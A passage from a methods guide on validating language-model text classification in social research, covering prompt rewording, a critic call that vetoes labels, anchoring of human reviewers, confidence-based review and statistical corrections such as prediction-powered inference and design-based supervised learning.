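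The near miss is "The government opened the border in 2015 and still has no plan." The comment is negative and concerns immigration, so a model could easily answer yes. The exclusion doesn't clearly prevent this, because it doesn't define "reasonable". A model or a careful human coder could classify the criticism as unfair and answer yes without breaking the rule.

The rewritten prompt asks what the comment criticizes and gives policy criticism its own answer:

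> 1. Whom or what does the comment criticize or reject? Choose every answer that applies.
> (a) Immigrants, or a group of immigrants
> (b) A government, party, law or policy
> (c) Someone or something else
> (d) Nobody and nothing
>
> 2. For each answer you chose from (a) to (c), copy the words that express the criticism. Do not choose (a) unless the words are about immigrants themselves.

A program then assigns the label whenever the answers include (a). The table shows how a model following the instructions should answer for the near miss and for two comments that belong in the category. The second comment is a translation of one that all six crowdworkers in the TikTok study considered hostile, and the third is invented.

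| Comment | Answer | Words copied | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government opened the border in 2015 and still has no plan. | (b) | "still has no plan" | No |
| But most of those who "immigrate" don't work. | (a) | "don't work" | Yes |
| The government let in thousands of criminals. | (a), (b) | "criminals", "let in" | Yes |

With the rewrite, the answer no longer depends on whether the criticism is reasonable. The rewrite also allows for comments that criticize both the government and immigrants, so policy criticism doesn't cancel real hostility. A model could still choose (a) for the near miss if it treats objecting to an open border as dislike of the people who crossed it. The copied words would then make the error easier to notice. A program can check that those words occur in the comment, but it can't easily check that they support the answer.

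The rewritten prompt changes the definition, the number of answers and the evidence required, and it drops the term "anti-immigrant". If it performed better, a researcher could not tell which change had helped without testing them one at a time. The TikTok study has the same problem. Anglin and colleagues recommend using one set of labelled texts to choose a prompt and another to check it, because the highest-scoring of many prompts may have scored well partly by chance.

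## Second checks, human review and statistical correction

Even with a good prompt, a classifier will mislabel some items in a large collection. A second model call or a human reviewer can correct individual labels. A statistical correction uses a reviewed sample to adjust the totals or regression results based on the labels, without changing the labels themselves.

### A second model call that can veto labels

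After their audit exposed the errors in GPT-4o's labels for the Apache emails, Dunivin and colleagues added a critic, which is a second call to the same model. It rechecked only positive labels, and only for the four codes with the most errors. The critic receives the code's definition, the email and the first call's rationale, then follows these steps:

1. Check whether the rationale relies on meta-discussion (debate about a criterion).
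2. Check whether the rationale misinterprets the code, especially by breaching an exclusion.
3. If neither error is present, keep the label.
4. If there is an error, look for another reason that still supports the label, and veto the label only if none remains.
5. Write a short explanation and a decision in a fixed format.

The fourth step matters because an email can mention a mentor's vote in one paragraph and praise the mentors' work in another, and only the praise is a good reason for the label Mentor Engagement. The prompt states this rule twice because the critic tended to reject a label as soon as it found one bad reason, but the critic still sometimes broke the rule.

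For two of the four codes, Dunivin and colleagues added clauses about recurring errors. One clause, for Mentor Engagement, is that the length of a mentorship does not show its quality. They call such clauses especially effective but do not report scores for the critic without them.

They tested the critic on the 60 audited labels for each code. The counts below follow from the rates they report.

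| Code | Wrong labels before | Vetoes | Wrongful vetoes | Wrong labels after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor Engagement | 32 of 60 (53%) | 34 | 7 | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Technical and Market | 28 of 60 (47%) | 23 | 2 | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| Cultural Alignment | 16 of 60 (27%) | 15 | 3 | 4 of 45 (9%) |
| Policy Compliance | 12 of 60 (20%) | 7 | 0 | 5 of 53 (9%) |

Overall, the critic removed 67 of 88 wrong labels and 12 of 152 correct ones. For Mentor Engagement, it removed a quarter of the correct labels. These results may somewhat overstate the critic's accuracy, because the error types in its prompt came from the same audit.

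### Why the largest gains are doubtful

Dunivin and colleagues also estimated F1 for the whole process, using 150 randomly chosen emails together with the audit. F1 rose by 0.04 for Policy Compliance, 0.05 for Cultural Alignment, 0.18 for Technical and Market, and 0.25 for Mentor Engagement.

The two largest gains are probably much too high. If $\pi$ is the share of emails that belong in the category and $r$ is the share that the model labels, then

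$$\text{correct labels as a share of all emails} = \frac{F_1(\pi + r)}{2}$$

For Mentor Engagement, $\pi$ is 0.04, and the critic lowered $r$ from 0.047 to 0.033 while F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79. By those figures, correct labels increased from 2.4% to 2.9% of all emails, but a critic that can only remove labels cannot increase the number of correct ones. The likely cause is the small sample, since the two values of $r$ represent 7 and 5 emails. Applying the audit's veto rates to the first-stage result gives an F1 of about 0.58. The same calculation for Technical and Market also gives about 0.58, while the reported F1 is 0.69.

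A smaller gain makes sense because the critic is not given the cases that the first call missed. By this calculation, the critic raises precision for Mentor Engagement from about 51% to 83% but lowers recall from about 60% to 45%. It is therefore more useful to a researcher who needs examples with few false positives than to one who needs to find every case.

About 15% of the first-stage decisions were positive, so rechecking only those takes 85% fewer calls than rechecking everything. Dunivin and colleagues therefore suggest making the first call inclusive and letting the critic remove the excess labels. If a sample of negatives reveals many missed cases, they suggest a reversed critic that adds the label whenever it finds one valid reason. They did not test the reversed critic.

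Showing the critic an earlier answer may also bias it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It chose the right label for 21.6% of them when it saw only the message, and for 11.3% when the prompt included the old label. Adding a warning to ignore the old label did not fully remove this bias. The rates were then 29.7% without the old label and 22.5% with it.

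That experiment presented the old label as background, whereas the Apache critic was instructed to look for mistakes. The critic's wrongful vetoes suggest that these instructions pushed it partly toward disagreeing with the first label. A fair test would run the same critic with and without the first rationale.

### Human reviewers and the model's answer

People also tend to accept a label they have already seen. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers assign 20 themes to 200 quotations from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines in New York. Five people read each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

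The crowdworkers' majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's labels by 40% when the crowdworkers worked alone, and by 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. With suggestions, the number of quotations they labeled "Basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19. GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the assisted labels served as the gold labels, although its own labels had not changed. A research team that validates a model this way could mistake its reviewers' deference to the model for the model's accuracy.

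Some of the added labels may have been correct. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) reports cases where a model found examples that human annotators had missed. The annotators in that project recorded their own judgment before seeing the model's output, so the output could help them without influencing their first answer.

Reviewers seem particularly likely to miss errors that depend on a definition. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check values that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions. The reviewers caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of the errors that required applying the definition rules, which appeared at the bottom of every screen. Each figure comes from very few tables, and checking a number differs from judging a text, but over-inference is also an error in applying a definition.

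Reviewers in that experiment also rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in the correct value. A bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no clear difference. Reviewers who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct values.

Annotators may take longer when they can't see the model's answer. In a small test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50% longer without the model's labels, and agreement fell only slightly. But those annotators had no formal definitions to apply, and Schroeder and colleagues did not find that suggestions saved time. For a validation sample of a few hundred texts, the extra time is probably worth it.

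### How to set up a review

The reviewed texts should come from the collection under study, because a test set with extra positive cases can hide a high error rate. The simplest design draws one random sample from the texts the model labeled positive and another from those it labeled negative. The first sample shows how many positive labels are wrong, and the second shows how many cases the model missed. Each result must then be weighted by the number of texts in the collection that received that label.

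The sample should also include extra near misses, since those are the texts on which an exclusion criterion matters. Researchers can look for them among texts that use the category's vocabulary or that get different labels from two prompts. To keep the extra near misses from distorting the overall estimate, researchers have to record each text's chance of selection and weight the text by the inverse of that chance. A text with a one-in-ten chance, for example, counts as ten texts.

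Reviewers should see the text and the codebook but not the model's label or rationale. They should see positives and negatives in mixed order, because a reviewer who knows that every text has a positive label can guess what the model decided. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) instead shows human judges two conflicting model outputs, so that there is no single suggestion to accept. That may reduce anchoring, but it does not help when both outputs contain the same mistake.

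Two people should label each text independently before they discuss their disagreements. If they disagree often about the same kind of text, the definition is probably unclear. The team should then revise the codebook, relabel the reviewed texts under the new version and run the model again with that version, so that the human and model labels are based on the same rules.

Revising a codebook may improve the labels only slightly. After studying a Llama model's errors, Tai and Li revised a codebook on how politicians claim credit, then tested the revision with a Gemma model on 172 documents. Macro-F1 rose from 0.700 to 0.717, a difference that could be due to chance. They also warn that a revision based on one model's errors can affect another model differently. The final test therefore requires new texts.

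### Choosing cases by confidence

Many teams send only the model's least confident labels to reviewers. This works if wrong labels usually have lower confidence than correct ones. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) tested this for Qwen3-32B on four datasets using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The average was between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the method used to obtain the confidence score.

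The confidence scores were also coarse. On a set of film reviews, the model used only eight different scores, and more than half of its answers were scored at exactly 95%. A team could reach 97.9% accuracy by sending 23.6% of the reviews to people, but had to send 39.7% to reach 98%, because no cut-off lay in between. Using the probabilities of the digits in the model's answer gave finer scores and reduced the share needed for 98% accuracy to 28.1%.

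Newer models' probabilities also contain some useful information. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on news sentences that five people had each labelled as factual, opinion or mixed. Among sentences that a model called factual, a higher probability generally meant that more of the five people agreed. The same was true for opinion, but there was no clear trend for "mixed".

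Low confidence is therefore a reasonable way to find extra cases for review, but reviewers still need a random sample of confident labels. Confidence also stayed high in the toxicity experiments when the prompt contained the wrong definition, so reviewing only uncertain labels could miss a fault that affects the whole dataset.

### Human-approved rules at Meta

In 2026, Meta described a production system that combines several of these safeguards. It classifies data fields so that other software can apply the right privacy controls. A typical field that might be misclassified is one named "age" that sets how long cached data may be kept. Treating it as a person's age would needlessly restrict everything that uses the field.

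Fixed rules decide about 85% of cases, and a language model handles the rest. When the system finds a stable pattern in reviewed labels, it proposes a new rule. Engineers test the rule on separate reviewed examples, then run it on realistic traffic without affecting decisions. A person must approve any rule that could change how the company protects sensitive data. In one case, a broad rule increased the number of automatic decisions but missed more examples of a sensitive category, so the team narrowed it before release.

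Meta's system hides any existing privacy label from the model so that the model can't copy it. It also keeps human-reviewed labels separate from model-generated ones. Meta reports that one version seemed to improve when engineers scored it against the same model's earlier labels, but when they compared it with the human labels, they found that it had drifted from the policy's intent.

Meta's system sends a case to a person when confidence is low, when three model judges disagree, when the category is rare and sensitive, or when removing one weak piece of evidence changes the label. The three judges are the same model with different prompts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reviewers. Meta's account shows that a large company can run such a process, but it gives no overall error rates and doesn't show how many wrong labels the process prevents.

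### Correcting a prevalence estimate

A reviewed sample can correct a total even if nobody fixes the remaining labels. In the invented collection used earlier to explain the error measures, a model labels 690 of 10,000 texts as positive. Reviewers check 200 of the 690 positives and confirm 130. They also check 300 of the 9,310 negatives and find 2 true cases.

| | Texts in the collection | Reviewed | True cases found | Estimated true cases |
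|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's positives | 690 | 200 | 130 (65%) | 448.5 |
| Model's negatives | 9,310 | 300 | 2 (0.67%) | 62.1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | | 510.6 |

The estimated prevalence is about 5.1%, compared with the model's 6.9%. Reviewing only the positives would have given 4.5%, because it would have left out every case the model missed.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the negatives. Each true case in that sample represents 31 texts, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate by 0.3 percentage points. The 95% interval for 2 cases in 300 is 0.08% to 2.4%, or about 8 to 220 missed texts. The interval for the positives is 58% to 71%, or roughly 400 to 490 true cases. Combining the two intervals gives a prevalence of roughly 4.4% to 6.8%.

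The model's recall is even less certain. The best estimate is 88%, but the interval for the negatives alone gives a range of 67% to 98%. If reviewers checked 1,200 negatives and found 8 true cases, the estimate of missed texts would stay at 62, but its interval would narrow to about 27 to 122.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) applies a similar correction to a single random sample. Halterman and Keith recommend it for estimating how common a category is. The researcher first calculates the share of all texts that the model labels. People then label a random sample, and the researcher subtracts the model's average error on that sample from its overall share:

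$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_j) - Y_j\bigr)$$

Here $f(X)$ is 1 if the model labels a text and 0 if not, $Y$ is the human label, $N$ is the size of the collection and $n$ is the size of the sample. Suppose that in a random sample of 500 texts, the model labels 35 and people label 26. The model's share is 1.8 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 6.9% minus 1.8 points, or 5.1%.

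The 95% interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_{f}}{N} + \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_{f-Y}}{n}}$$

The first variance measures how much the model's labels vary, and the second measures how much its errors vary. If the model made 12 false labels and missed 3 cases in the sample, the margin would be about 1.6 points. The 500 human labels alone would give an estimate of 5.2% with a margin of about 1.9 points. Adding the model's labels therefore narrows the margin a little, and a more accurate model would narrow it further.

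### Design-based supervised learning

Design-based supervised learning (DSL) extends the idea to regressions, for example to test whether protests affect how people vote. It can also handle samples in which some texts had a higher chance of review. Wang and Li write the correction for each text as

$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - g_i)$$

where $g_i$ is a prediction, $S_i$ is 1 if a person reviewed the text and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the text's chance of review. Suppose the model wrongly labels ten near misses, each with a one-in-ten chance of review, and a person reviews one of them. The nine unreviewed texts keep the value 1, and the reviewed text gets $1 + 10(0 - 1) = -9$. The ten values add up to zero, which is the correct total. The regression then uses these corrected values as its outcome.

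In the simplest version, $g_i$ is the language model's label. DSL instead trains a small statistical model on the reviewed texts to predict the human label from the language model's output and other known facts, such as the year or region.

That extra step made a difference in Wang and Li's tests on hate-speech and protest data. The simple correction with yes-or-no labels gave slightly larger errors than human labels alone in all six comparisons, while DSL gave errors 7% to 18% smaller. Replacing the yes-or-no labels with the language model's probabilities improved the simple correction by 3% to 21% and DSL by 1% to 4%.

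A corrected estimate can still miss real effects. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. DSL and a related method reduced false findings to the expected rate but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. When no effect existed, using 100 human labels alone gave a false finding in about 10% of cases, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers combined human and model labels without a correction. The models are now old, but the trade-off remains because the human sample limits how precise a corrected estimate can be.

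### Why correction cannot repair an incomplete codebook

Both methods treat the human labels as correct. They can correct the errors when a model misapplies a written rule, but they can't make up for a rule missing from the codebook. In Halterman and Keith's simulation, the correction method, DSL, adjusted the model's labels toward those of simulated experts who also counted violent events as protests, so the estimated effect of protest stayed biased.

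The size of the bias can be calculated. In the simulation, peaceful protests make up 14.4% of the records and raise the outcome by 1, while violent events make up 5% and change it by an amount $b$. With the incomplete codebook, the regression estimates the average effect of the two together:

$$\frac{0.144 \times 1 + 0.05 \times b}{0.194}$$

The paper gives $b$ as −5, which would produce an estimate of about −0.5 and make peaceful protest look harmful. But the axis of its chart runs only from 0.6 to 1.2, so the simulation probably used $b = -0.5$, which gives an estimate of about 0.6. The true effect is 1, so the estimate is too low with either value of $b$.

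Halterman and Keith ran this simulation only with DSL, but they point out that the same logic applies to PPI. In the invented collection, 500 texts belong in the category and 600 are near misses. Reviewers whose codebook left out the exclusion would accept all 1,100. PPI would then move the estimate from 6.9% to about 11%, further from the true 5%.

Giving the model a better codebook would not help if the reviewers still used the incomplete one. Halterman and Keith call this a procedural error. The model's more accurate labels would look like mistakes, and the correction would again move the estimate toward 11%.
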